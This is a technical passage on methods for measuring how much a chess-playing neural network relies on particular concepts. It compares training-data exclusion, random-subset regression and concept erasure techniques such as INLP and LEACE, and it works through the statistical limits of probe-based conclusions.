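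The assumption of proportional harm is a more serious problem than the margins. With the learning curve n/(n + 10,000), the single drops are 12.4 and 20.7, which are already close to the concepts' own effects. The equations would change them to −3 and 23, which is much worse than leaving them uncorrected.

The joint exclusion is useful as a test of the assumption. According to the equations, excluding both concepts should weaken the agent by a + b = −3 + 23 = 20 points, but the joint agent would be 28 points weaker. With margins of 3.5 points on all three drops, the predicted and measured values should agree to within about 4.6 points, so a gap of 8 would be enough to reject the assumption. However, adding the joint drop to the equations as a third measurement hardly narrows the margins for a and b.

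If the test fails, the researcher can replace p and q with the share of its value that each concept actually loses. On this learning curve, B loses only 13% of its value when two thirds of its examples are removed, and A loses 27% when 80% are removed. With these figures the equations give 10 and 18 again, and the margin for A is only 3.7 points. The equations work well when the losses in value are small, which is also when they are least needed. But the researcher has to measure the learning curve first, which is hard to do precisely with partial exclusions.

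### Many random exclusions

A researcher can also run a large number of random exclusions and work out by regression what each part of the data contributed. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image recognition. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos of animals and vehicles. For every test photo they then fitted a formula:

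predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁·s₁ + θ₂·s₂ + … + θ₅₀₀₀₀·s₅₀₀₀₀

The margin is the network's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Each s is 1 if the network trained on the corresponding image and 0 if it didn't, and the weight θ is that image's contribution to the margin. The fit pushes small weights to zero because most training images should have no effect on a given test photo.

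Selecting training images at random makes it possible to estimate the effects of similar images separately. Two photos of the same kind of truck may affect a network in much the same way, but whether one is in a training set is almost independent of whether the other is. To test the formula on exclusions that weren't random, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images and retrained. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.96, and 0.90 in a second test with satellite images.

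Estimating a separate weight for each of a million chess positions would require training far too many networks. Tossing a coin to decide whether to exclude each concept would require a practical number of networks, but it wouldn't separate the concepts' effects, because excluding A also removes the 80,000 positions it shares with B. With two concepts, the coin tosses produce four kinds of agent. Performance drops by 0 points when neither concept is excluded, 22 when only A is, 26 when only B is, and 28 when both are. The regression gives A the average of 22 − 0 and 28 − 26, which is 12, and gives B 16. These are the Shapley values again.

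A better method is to leave out a random share of each group in the four-way table. For one agent, this might exclude 70% of the positions with only A, 10% of those with only B and 40% of those with both. The regression then relates each agent's drop to the shares of A and B excluded from its training. This only reduces the problem, because the shared positions make up most of the examples of both concepts. If the shares for the three groups are drawn independently and vary equally, the excluded shares of A and B still have a correlation of 0.87.

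The formula is also unreliable for subsets very different from those it was fitted on. A random half of the positions always contains about half of the examples of A. On the learning curve used above, excluding half of A causes a drop of 1.5 points, so a straight line through the results would predict a drop of 3 points for excluding all of it, but the true drop is 12.4 points. Ilyas and colleagues removed far less, at most 2.6% of the images. They also warn that a linear formula can't be right for every possible subset, and that formulas fitted on subsets of different sizes are good at predicting different kinds of removal.

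One advantage is that researchers can use the same networks to answer any number of questions. Ilyas and colleagues used one pool of networks for all their test photos. In chess, a researcher could measure every network's error on positions with only B, then on positions with an exposed king, and so on, without playing a game.

### New positions and changed scores

The designs so far use only positions already in the file. If too few of them have B without A, a program can generate more. In the example, 80,000 new positions with only B would bring the total back to 120,000, all of them different.

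One could separate the bishop pair from the knight pair by starting with positions that have both. Say White has two bishops and a knight, and Black has a bishop and two knights. Removing one knight from each side leaves White with two bishops against a bishop and a knight. White still has the only bishop pair, neither side has a knight pair, and the material balance is unchanged.

The new positions need to be tested for legality, because removing a piece can leave the side that has just moved in check. When this happened in Spinnato's Shapley calculation, he let the other side move instead, and if the position was still illegal, he scored it as a draw. For training data, it would be safer to discard such positions, since a false draw would teach the network a wrong evaluation.

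The new positions also need new scores. Spinnato gave Stockfish a tenth of a second for each altered board. At that rate, scoring 80,000 positions would take a little over two hours. The new scores have to be on the same scale as those in the Leela file. The regular agent also has to train on the new positions, or the restricted agent would have training data that the regular agent lacks.

A harder problem is that such positions may not resemble those in real games. The missing knight may have been the only defender of a pawn, so the network would train on many positions where a piece or pawn is about to be captured. Stockfish's standard filter would help by removing positions in which the best move is a capture. The new positions are probably too artificial if adding them noticeably changes the regular agent's strength. This design can't be used for nested concepts.

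One could change the scores of positions with A instead of deleting the positions. The network would then still train on all 120,000 examples of B. For example, if an analysis values the bishop pair at half a pawn, the program could subtract half a pawn from the score of the side that has it. The remaining score would still reflect the kings, the pawns and everything else on the board.

An agent trained this way would learn that the bishop pair is worth nothing, which is different from never learning its value. This difference is large for the queen. An agent that never saw a position where only one side had a queen still valued queens at not much less than usual, but one trained on scores with the queen's value removed would give its queen away.

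Ilyas and colleagues found that changing training examples affected their image networks much more than deleting them. For half of the photos they tested, removing at most about 250 training images was enough to make a network misclassify the photo. When they gave the chosen images a wrong label instead, 35 were enough. Drops from changed scores are therefore not comparable with drops from exclusion. Changing scores is most useful for small, well-defined bonuses such as the bishop pair, where subtracting the average value has few other effects.

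### Experiments with filtered text

Researchers have tried some of these designs on language models by filtering sentences out of the training text. Misra and Mahowald tested whether their models preferred a phrase like "a beautiful five days" to each of four faulty versions, such as one with the adjective and the numeral swapped. A model that guessed would pass one test in 16. Models trained on the full text passed about 70%. Models trained without the 2,448 examples of the construction still passed 47%, so they must have learned a good deal about it from other sentences.

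To find out which ones, Misra and Mahowald ran joint exclusions. They removed each kind of related phrase together with the construction and, where possible, also removed it while leaving the construction in. The related phrases included "a few days", where "a" also comes before a plural, and sentences like "five miles is a long way", which treat an amount as a single thing. They replaced the removed text with repeats of other sentences so that all models trained on the same number of words. As a control, they removed 571,874 random utterances, as many as their largest filter removed.

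When the construction was missing from the training data, removing the sentences that treat amounts as singular made new examples of it 36.5% less likely on average. The same removal had a much smaller effect when the construction was present. Removing both therefore did more harm than the sum of removing each alone, which is the sign of substitution. Removing only the related phrases would have suggested that they hardly matter. The placebo did less harm than most of the targeted filters.

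In their largest filter, a kind of balanced exclusion, Misra and Mahowald removed sentences until adjectives and numerals were equally likely to follow "a" or "an". In ordinary English, an adjective is about 15 times as likely as a numeral to follow them, which could by itself make a network assign a higher probability to "a beautiful five days" than to "a five beautiful days". This filter had one of the strongest effects. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which seem most similar to "a beautiful five days", had almost no effect, so resemblance is evidently a poor guide to which examples a network learns from.

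They also replaced the construction with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days", instead of deleting it. The models then passed 43% of the tests on the correct version, compared with 47% after deletion. As with the image networks, changed examples did more harm than missing ones, but the difference is small.

Other studies have directly measured the damage to neighbouring concepts. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (*Filtered Corpus Training*, 2024) removed the direct examples of 15 grammatical phenomena from Wikipedia text, one phenomenon at a time, and retrained. The effects were generally modest, according to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026). On average, removing examples of one phenomenon did not harm performance on related phenomena more than on unrelated ones.

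For each of the same 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues then used influence functions to find the 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the text, that most helped the model with the phenomenon without containing it. They retrained without those sentences and tested the new models on all 15 phenomena. They trained five new models for each exclusion and compared each with a model that had started from the same random weights and read the remaining sentences in the same order.

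Accuracy on the targeted phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points. Accuracy on other phenomena also fell, by an average of 2.2 points in the same grammatical category and 0.4 points in different categories. For all 15 phenomena and all five starting points, accuracy on the target fell more than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

The study also allows a rough check of the assumption that harm is proportional to overlap. Two phenomena of the same category shared 11.7% of their 60,000 sentences on average, and two of different categories shared 5.8%. If harm were proportional, the damage to phenomena of the same category should have been about twice as large as the damage to those of different categories, but it was more than five times as large. This is not a strict test, because the averages come from different phenomena, some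 of them easier to damage than others, but it suggests that an overlap count alone won't predict the damage accurately.

For five phenomena, the text contained at least 60,000 direct examples. Removing 60,000 of these lowered accuracy less than removing 60,000 of the influential sentences that don't contain the phenomenon. If chess networks learn similarly, the overlap table leaves out part of the damage, because excluding A may also remove positions that lack B but helped the network learn B.

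The losses aren't a pure measure of importance either. They were largest for phenomena the models had barely learned in the first place. One exception is a rule about "only", on which the models scored 82% and still lost 42 points more than after the random removal. A large drop can therefore mean that a network's knowledge depends on few examples, regardless of how important that knowledge is.

### What the designs cost

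At 12 hours per agent on Pálsson's graphics card, the designs compare as follows. Each row includes the regular agent.

| Design | Agents | One of each | Eight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts: A, B, both | 4 | 48 hours | 16 days |
| Six concepts, each alone (plain or balanced) | 7 | 84 hours | 28 days |
| Six concepts, alone and in pairs | 22 | 264 hours | 88 days |
| Six concepts, all combinations | 64 | 768 hours | 256 days |

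The matches come on top. With 9,000 games for each restricted agent, the 64 combinations need 567,000 games before any repeats.

Exact Shapley values for six concepts require all 64 agents. The 22 agents are enough if groups of three or more concepts have no interaction beyond those between their pairs. In that case, a concept's Shapley value is its single drop plus half of its interaction with each of the other five. For A in the two-concept example, this gives 22 − 20/2 = 12, as before. With overlapping filters, the condition won't hold exactly, since some positions have three of the concepts at once.

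Large combinations also remove a lot of data. Each of the six filters removes less than 14%, but together they could remove more than half. Part of the drop would then come from training on much less data, and the placebo exclusions would make the experiment more expensive.

These training times are long for a hobbyist's computer but ordinary for research. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models in about 5,700 hours on data-centre graphics cards, slightly less than the 6,144 hours needed to train eight agents of each of the 64 kinds. The regression on random halves would take far longer. Ilyas and colleagues' image networks took 17 seconds each to train, but at 12 hours each, 300,000 chess networks would take one card 411 years.

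Most purposes don't require the full set of combinations. The overlap table shows which pairs are worth separating. For one such pair, a researcher could train five kinds of agent: the regular agent, one without A, one without B, one without both, and a balanced agent without A. Training eight of each would take 20 days. If the balanced agent is clearly stronger than the unbalanced agent without A, the difference estimates the damage to B that weighting can repair, and the agent without both shows whether the equations can be trusted for the rest.

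## Removing a concept from a network that is already trained

Excluding a concept from training means retraining the network, which is impractical if the network took months to train on thousands of graphics cards. Concept erasure needs no retraining. A researcher removes the information about a concept from the trained network's activations while it runs, and measures how its output changes.

Exclusion measures how well a network could have played if it had never trained on positions with the concept, while erasure measures how much the present network relies on it. The results can differ because a network trained without knight pairs can adjust its weights to make up for their absence, which a finished network can't do. Luck in training matters less for erasure, since the same network plays with and without the information. But correlated concepts cause errors here too, because their representations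 in the activations overlap.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method of erasure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Run many positions through the network and record the activations x of one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from x. Its weights w point in the direction that separates "yes" from "no".
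3. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w:

x′ = x − w·(w·x)/(w·w)

4. Train a new probe on x′ and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.

After step 3, w·x′ is zero for every position, so the old probe can no longer distinguish them. The vectors for which w·x is zero form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry some information about the concept and a new probe can find the next one. After the last round, the researcher applies all the projections to the activations and runs the remaining layers as usual.

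*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) used this method to test which information a network needs. It erased parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model BERT and measured the effect on the model's word predictions. Worse predictions were taken as evidence that the model had been using the information. As a control, the same number of randomly chosen directions were removed. The results confirmed that a model can encode a property without using it. The equivalent in chess would be to erase the concept of the knight pair from an engine's network and have the altered engine play against the original.

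### When the probe leans on a neighbour

INLP removes whatever the probe uses, which may include more than the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe can use correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

To see why, suppose a layer has just two activations, a knight signal and a bishop signal. Here, "knight pair" means that only one side has a pair of knights, and "bishop pair" means the same for bishops.

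| Position has | Knight signal, bishop signal | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 0.5, 1 | −0.3, 0.4 |
| Only the knight pair | 2, −1 | 1.2, −1.6 |
| Only the bishop pair | −2, 1 | −1.2, 1.6 |
| Neither | −0.5, −1 | 0.3, −0.4 |

The knight signal is positive exactly when the position has the knight pair, so a probe that ignores the bishop signal makes no mistakes. But its margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example, is only 0.5. Common training methods favour a wide margin. The widest one here belongs to the probe

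0.8 · knight signal + 0.6 · bishop signal

which gives 1 for both groups with the knight pair and −1 for both groups without it. Its margin is 1, twice as wide, with no gain in accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin probe does this whenever the correlated feature points the right way for the hardest examples, which in this case are the positions with both pairs and with neither.

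Projecting out this probe's direction gives the last column. In positions with the bishop pair, the bishop signal used to be 1. Now it is 0.4 or 1.6, depending on whether the position also has the knight pair, so it mixes the two concepts. A new probe could still detect the knight pair. With the frequencies from the earlier verdict on the knight pair (5% of positions have both pairs, 3% only the knight pair, 5% only the bishop pair), it would be right about 79% of the time on balanced data. A second round removes the one remaining direction and sets both signals to zero in every position. An engine that had used only the bishop signal would now play worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using the knight pair.

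To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers that did not use a given concept and then erased that concept, which should have changed nothing. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and the erased concept was sentence length, which they had correlated with the answer. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. When the concept was negation words such as "never", a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicted another also ended up guessing, unless negation was uncorrelated with contradiction. On two sets of tweets, accuracy dropped below 60%.

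Stopping the removal as soon as accuracy falls doesn't solve the problem. When length and the correct answer agreed in 80% of cases, the number-word classifier already depended more on length at that point than it had before the removal. Changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

In a forum comment that cites this paper, Ravfogel grants that such constructions exist but maintains that the methods work in practice. The experiments were designed to expose the flaw, and the researchers chose the correlations themselves. But the network's owner usually doesn't know how strongly the concepts are correlated in the activations, so a drop in performance after INLP is weak evidence without a control. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that an erasure method leaves a network unchanged if it doesn't use the concept. Erasing the five-pawn concept from Stockfish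 would be a rough version of this check, but an easy one to pass, because that concept probably correlates little with anything important.

### Erasing in one step

Mean projection is a simpler method. It subtracts the average activation at positions without the concept from the average at positions with it, then removes the resulting direction in a single step. In tests on gender in word representations, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed other information less, since randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours than after INLP.

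Belrose and colleagues (2023) improved on this with LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. They prove that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept, that is, when δ is zero. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, in average squared distance, that achieves this. For a yes/no concept, the formula is

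x′ = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where μ is the average activation and Σ the matrix of covariances between activations. The fraction measures how strongly x shows the concept, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. Unlike INLP, LEACE needs no probes or repeated rounds, changes activations along only one direction, and comes with a guarantee for the data it was fitted on. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that INLP makes random changes to the activations along with the intended one, and that the other two methods are more targeted.

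Even so, LEACE can't completely hide a concept without partly hiding the concepts correlated with it. In the invented example, the bishop signal averages 0.25 in positions with the knight pair and −0.89 in those without. LEACE has to make these averages equal, because otherwise a probe could guess the knight pair from the bishop signal. It does this mainly by subtracting 1.05 from the bishop signal in every position with the knight pair. A position with both pairs then has a bishop signal of −0.05, about halfway between the values for having the bishop pair and lacking it.

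### Protecting a second concept

We can avoid this by fitting LEACE on a sample with equally many positions from each of the four groups. The bishop signal then averages zero both with and without the knight pair, so δ contains only the knight signal and the erasure leaves the bishop signal unchanged. This is the counterpart of a balanced exclusion, but it takes minutes instead of days. In ordinary positions, a probe could still predict the knight pair from the bishop pair, but that is acceptable if we want to know whether the network uses the knight pair itself. This method doesn't work for nested concepts, because one of the four groups is empty.

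CausaLM, by Feder and colleagues (2021), protects a second concept by training. They continue to train a finished language model with two extra tasks. One is to predict the concept they want to remove, but with the training signal reversed, so that the model's internal representation becomes *less* useful for this prediction. The other is to predict a control concept, with the normal signal, so that the information about it stays. They then build the same classifier on the altered and the original model and compare the two sets of predictions. A chess version could minimise

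error of the scores + error in predicting the bishop pair − λ · error in predicting the knight pair

where λ sets how hard the training pushes the knight pair out.

This protects only the concepts that the researcher has named, just as the overlap table covers only concepts with a rule. It also changes the network's weights, so the result no longer describes the original network alone. Kumar and colleagues tested training against a probe without a control concept. It reduced a classifier's reliance on negation words but left much of it in place, made no significant difference on the tweets, and introduced some reliance on sentence length. A control concept doesn't address these failures. And even if a probe can still predict the bishop pair, the network may not use it as before.

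### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures of how well an erasure works. Completeness is how thoroughly it removes the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changes other concepts. They measure both with validation probes trained on separate data, in which they make the target and the other concept independent so that a probe for one is less likely to rely on the other.

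If an erasure of a yes/no concept is complete, the validation probe should give "yes" a probability of one half. With p for the probability it actually gives,

completeness = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

For a concept that should stay as it was, let q be the probability of "yes" before the erasure and q′ the probability after it. Then

selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

Suppose that after erasing the knight pair, the probe for it still says "yes" with a probability of 60%, and that the probability for the bishop pair has fallen from 90% to 63%. The completeness is 0.8 and the selectivity 0.7. Canby and colleagues average both values over many examples and combine them into a single score, reliability, which is their harmonic mean:

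reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is low if either of the two values it combines is low. For example, an erasure that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero if the network clearly encodes the concept.

They tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". The target was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of a different noun just before the verb. For the last layer, an early version of the paper gives these results for four of the methods, each at its most reliable setting:

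| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes as few directions as possible) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (moves activations to the opposite value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (alters activations to fool a non-linear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it turns singular into plural instead of removing the distinction. Canby and colleagues suggest that this works better because activations that encode neither singular nor plural correspond to no real sentence. In chess, changing "yes" to "no" may be more natural, since in many real positions only one side lacks a knight pair. But the effect then has a different meaning, because an engine whose activations wrongly indicate that it has no knight pair differs from one whose activations carry no information either way.

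In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues confirm that every method trades completeness against selectivity, and that more complete and reliable methods affect a model's behaviour more. They also conclude that non-linear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones, but the table for the last layer doesn't show this, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the trade-off. Another group applied the same measures to two language models, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), and reported perfect completeness for its own method.

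Low completeness makes a concept look less important than it is, and low selectivity usually makes it look more important. Publishing both values with every erasure result would help readers judge the error in that result, as a table of overlaps does for exclusion.

### Pins and knight forks

Two studies from 2026 show these problems in chess networks. Both networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and choose moves without search.

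One of them uses activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations on one position with those from another. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which studied Leela's network, used a copy of the original position with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. If the two positions differed a lot, many activations would change at once, which is the fat-hand problem again.

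*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines absolute pins in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. A piece is absolutely pinned if moving it off the line between its king and an attacking piece would expose the king to check, which the rules forbid. A linear probe on the trained network detected pins far better than probes on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels. Patching activations along the pin direction, computed from the difference between averages like δ above, clearly changed the network's evaluations.

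The network may well use the concept of a pin, but the size of that effect isn't evidence that it does, because patching by the same amount along a placebo direction had a larger effect. The placebo direction represented a broader concept, alignment between a king and a sliding piece (a bishop, rook or queen). Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, which can also occur without a pin. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo's effect can't come from accidentally containing the pin direction. A random direction would have been a weaker control because it carries no chess information.

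The recommended move rarely changed either, even though the network's evaluation often moved from one range of values to another. The stability of the recommended move is more important for playing strength, because removing a concept can change many of a network's evaluations but barely lower its Elo if it still recommends the same moves.

The other study analyses Maia-3, a network that imitates human chess players. In a series of posts that begins with *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, Litman looked for where the smallest version of the network detects a knight fork. A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once, here the king and queen. He applied the network's output layer to the activations at each depth, which shows how highly the network would score each move if it stopped there. In about 92% of positions, the fork's score jumped at the attention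 layer of block 5 (the blocks are numbered 0 to 7).

A fork that wins the queen is almost always the best move, however, so the jump could mean that the network selects its best move at block 5. Litman first checked the second-best move, whose rating jumped there in only about 18% of positions. This rules out the possibility that the network recognises good moves in general at that block, but not that it selects a single best move there. As a better control, Litman deleted the enemy queen, so that the same knight move gave check but no longer forked anything. This move was the network's first choice in only 34% of 500 positions, yet its rating jumped at block 5 in about 70%, so selecting the best move can't fully explain the jump.

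Next, Litman moved the enemy king away and kept the queen, which separates the two parts of the fork:

| The knight move | Rating jumps at block 5 |
|---|---|
| Checks the king and attacks the queen | 92% |
| Only checks the king | 70% |
| Only attacks the queen | 32% |
| Does neither | 6% |

The check accounts for most of the effect. When he added up the ratings themselves, the fork's rating was about equal to the sum of its two parts' ratings at most depths, so the network seems to treat a fork largely as a check plus an attack on the queen. A researcher who had tested only forks would have attributed to the fork an effect that comes mostly from the check.

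Litman then removed the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between squares. Removing head 5 in block 5 lowered the fork's rating by 2.94 on average, which makes the fork about 19 times less likely relative to a move whose rating stays the same. Removing any other head he tested in that layer lowered the rating by at most 0.14. The fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions when he removed head 5, compared with at most 11 when he removed any other head.

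This shows that the head matters for knight forks, but not that it detects forks, because all the moves tested so far were knight moves. When Litman tested more moves, the network also relied on the head for ordinary strong knight moves, but not for a pawn move that forked the king and queen. The head seems to deal with knight moves, and part of what it does is lower the ratings of pointless ones. The obvious label, "fork detector", was wrong even though the removal was clean and had a large effect.

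### Compensation by later layers

Erasure can also make a concept look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's output changed, which partly compensated for the missing layer. This differs from substitution during training because no weights changed, but it can hide a concept's importance in a similar way.

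The online notes *Causal Interventions* recommend disabling the suspected backup together with the target. Suppose that erasing the knight pair from one layer lowers the network's rating by 2 Elo points, disabling the backup lowers it by 3, and doing both lowers it by 20. The combined drop is 15 points larger than the sum of the separate drops, which shows that each can stand in for the other. But a researcher has to suspect a particular backup first, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) warns that patching can miss effects spread over several components.

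Later layers can also recompute a concept that was erased from an earlier layer. Erasing the knight pair leaves the squares of all the knights in the activations, and a few non-linear steps are enough to count the knights. LEACE only prevents linear probes from recovering the concept. Belrose and colleagues apply it to each layer in turn, which makes recomputing the concept harder.

Late layers can also do the opposite and discard something that earlier layers have found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found chess puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output, usually outputting a quieter move instead. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the solution was still present after the last attention layer, so the network discarded it only after that point. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7%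 of the lost solutions. If erasing a concept destroyed one of these solutions in the middle layers, the network's move might not change, even though the network had been computing with the concept.

The effect of an erasure therefore depends on the layer, and the layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best place to erase. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) found that, in a chess model trained on lists of moves, probes were most accurate in later layers, while edits to the model's representation of the board worked best in earlier ones. Probing and patching also peaked at different layers in the pin study. It is safer to repeat the erasure at several layers and report all the results.

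### When to erase and when to exclude

Stockfish would be a convenient network for erasure. Each of its eight sub-networks starts with a linear layer, so a programmer can build the LEACE formula into that layer's weights without slowing the engine down. Only a few layers follow, which leaves little room for compensation. However, Stockfish also sends a value for each piece straight to the output, and these values would bypass the erasure and need separate treatment.

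Pálsson and Björnsson's rule for the knight pair would have to be changed, because it ignores which side has the pair. The signal that matters for the score is positive if the side to move has the pair and negative if the opponent does. If both cases are equally common, this signal averages zero whether or not the concept is present, so LEACE leaves it untouched and the engine plays almost as before. The researcher has to erase a concept with three values: only the side to move has the pair, only the opponent has it, or both or neither have it. Exclusion doesn't have this problem, because it removes the positions whichever side has the pair.

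Erasure is the better choice for studying a particular finished network, such as the official Stockfish, whose five training stages would be laborious to repeat. It also suits screening many concepts, because erasing each one takes only minutes, although the matches take longer. An erasure result is convincing if completeness and selectivity are high and erasing a closely related concept has a clearly smaller effect.

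Exclusion is better for measuring what the training data contributed, such as whether a network can learn to handle a queen against two rooks from other positions. It also suits concepts that a network encodes in a non-linear way or spreads over many components, because it doesn't require finding them in the activations first. For a network as small as Stockfish's, a researcher can use both methods, ideally erasing the concept from the regular agent that serves as the opponent in the exclusion matches. If excluding the knight pair lowers the score by 10 points and erasing it from the regular agent lowers it by 2, damage to the bishop pair during training becomes a likelier explanation for the difference, but only after paired erasures have made compensation unlikely.

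## Which conclusions about the network survive

Pálsson and Björnsson measured Elo drops mainly to judge probes. Retraining a network for every concept takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a probe on the finished network could show which concepts matter. In his thesis, Pálsson calls the Elo drop the "ground truth" for this comparison and suggests using it to study other networks and develop new probing methods. If correlated concepts distort the Elo drops, they also distort the conclusions about probes, though some of these conclusions would survive much larger errors than others.

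### How the probes scored

Pálsson and Björnsson tried three types of probe on the network's second layer: a linear probe, LightGBM, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. LightGBM combines many decision trees, each of which sorts positions by a series of yes/no questions about the activations. Because complex probes need more training data than simple ones, the researchers used one million positions.

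For each concept and probe, the researchers calculated the accuracy in the regular agent, the fall in accuracy from the regular to the restricted agent, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network with random weights. The table shows how closely each measure follows the Elo drop across the six concepts. The number in brackets is the average error in predicting each concept's Elo drop from a straight line fitted to the other five.

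| Probe | Accuracy in the regular agent | Fall in accuracy after exclusion | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.61) | 0.83 (5.68) | 0.64 (10.48) |
| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.77) | 0.87 (5.83) | 0.67 (10.15) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.84) | 0.92 (3.68) | 0.72 (8.90) |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that plain accuracy is an unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They recommend using a neural probe and, where retraining is possible, measuring the fall in accuracy. They did not find the untrained network useful as a baseline.

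As a baseline that uses no probe, predicting each Elo drop as the average of the other five gives an average error of 10.2 points. Plain accuracy barely improves on this, even with the neural probe, and the linear probe's gain over an untrained network predicts slightly worse than the baseline. Only the fall in accuracy predicts the Elo drops much better, with an error of 3.68 points for the neural probe.

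### What six concepts can show

Each correlation in the table rests on six points. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a simple way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation r. It starts by converting r to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n independent points, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.577 for six concepts. A 95% interval extends 1.96 · 0.577 = 1.13 on either side of z, and converting its ends back gives an interval for the correlation:

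| Measure (neural probe) | Correlation | z | Interval for z | Interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the regular agent | 0.73 | 0.93 | −0.20 to 2.06 | −0.20 to 0.97 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.46 to 2.72 | 0.43 to 0.99 |

Plain accuracy could therefore be unrelated to the Elo drop or follow it almost perfectly. The fall in accuracy is very probably related to the Elo drop, but we can't tell how closely.

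The calculation assumes that the six concepts are a random sample from a larger set, that they are independent, and that both measures roughly follow a bell curve. All three assumptions are questionable. Pálsson and Björnsson deliberately picked some concepts they expected to matter a great deal and one they expected not to matter at all, which tends to raise a correlation. The queen alone accounts for 53% of the variation in the Elo drops, and the five-pawn concept for another 25%. Several of the concepts also overlap. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

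The advice to use the fall in accuracy depends on the difference between 0.92 and 0.73. Both correlations involve the same Elo drops, so testing the difference also requires the correlation between the two probe measures, which the paper doesn't report. Whatever that correlation is, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level in a standard test. If that correlation were about 0.67, the same difference would need roughly 15 concepts to be significant. Training agents for nine more concepts would take Pálsson's graphics card four and a half days.

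The differences between the three types of probe are even smaller. All three show a closer relationship for the fall in accuracy than for plain accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results aren't independent confirmations, because they come from the same six concepts and seven networks.

### Two measurements of the same agent

A larger set of concepts would not remove another reason for doubt. The two quantities with the correlation of 0.92 are

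Elo drop = strength of the regular agent − strength of the restricted agent
fall in accuracy = accuracy in the regular agent − accuracy in the restricted agent

Both measures use the restricted agent, so anything that weakens it besides the missing concept can increase both numbers. Suppose excluding the bishop pair also damages the knight-pair concept. The agent then loses additional games. A probe for the bishop pair may also become less accurate, because the network now encodes a correlated feature less clearly, and Kumar and colleagues showed that probes often rely on such features. An unlucky training run could also increase both numbers. In either case, the two measures would agree partly because they share an error.

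This is an argument and not a finding, because nobody has tested it on these agents. But we can work out how large the shared error would have to be. Suppose that side effects of exclusion account for a share s of the variation in both measures, and that they are unrelated to everything else. They then contribute s to the correlation of 0.92, and only 0.92 − s reflects the concepts' own effects. Plain accuracy comes from the regular agent alone, so side effects contribute nothing to its correlation of 0.73. The fall in accuracy loses its advantage when

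0.92 − s = 0.73, so s = 0.19

At that point, both measures correlate at 0.81 with the concepts' own effects. A share of 19% corresponds to side effects whose standard deviation across concepts is just under 5 Elo points. That is not much compared with the damage in the invented example of concepts A and B, which was 12 points for one exclusion and 8 for the other.

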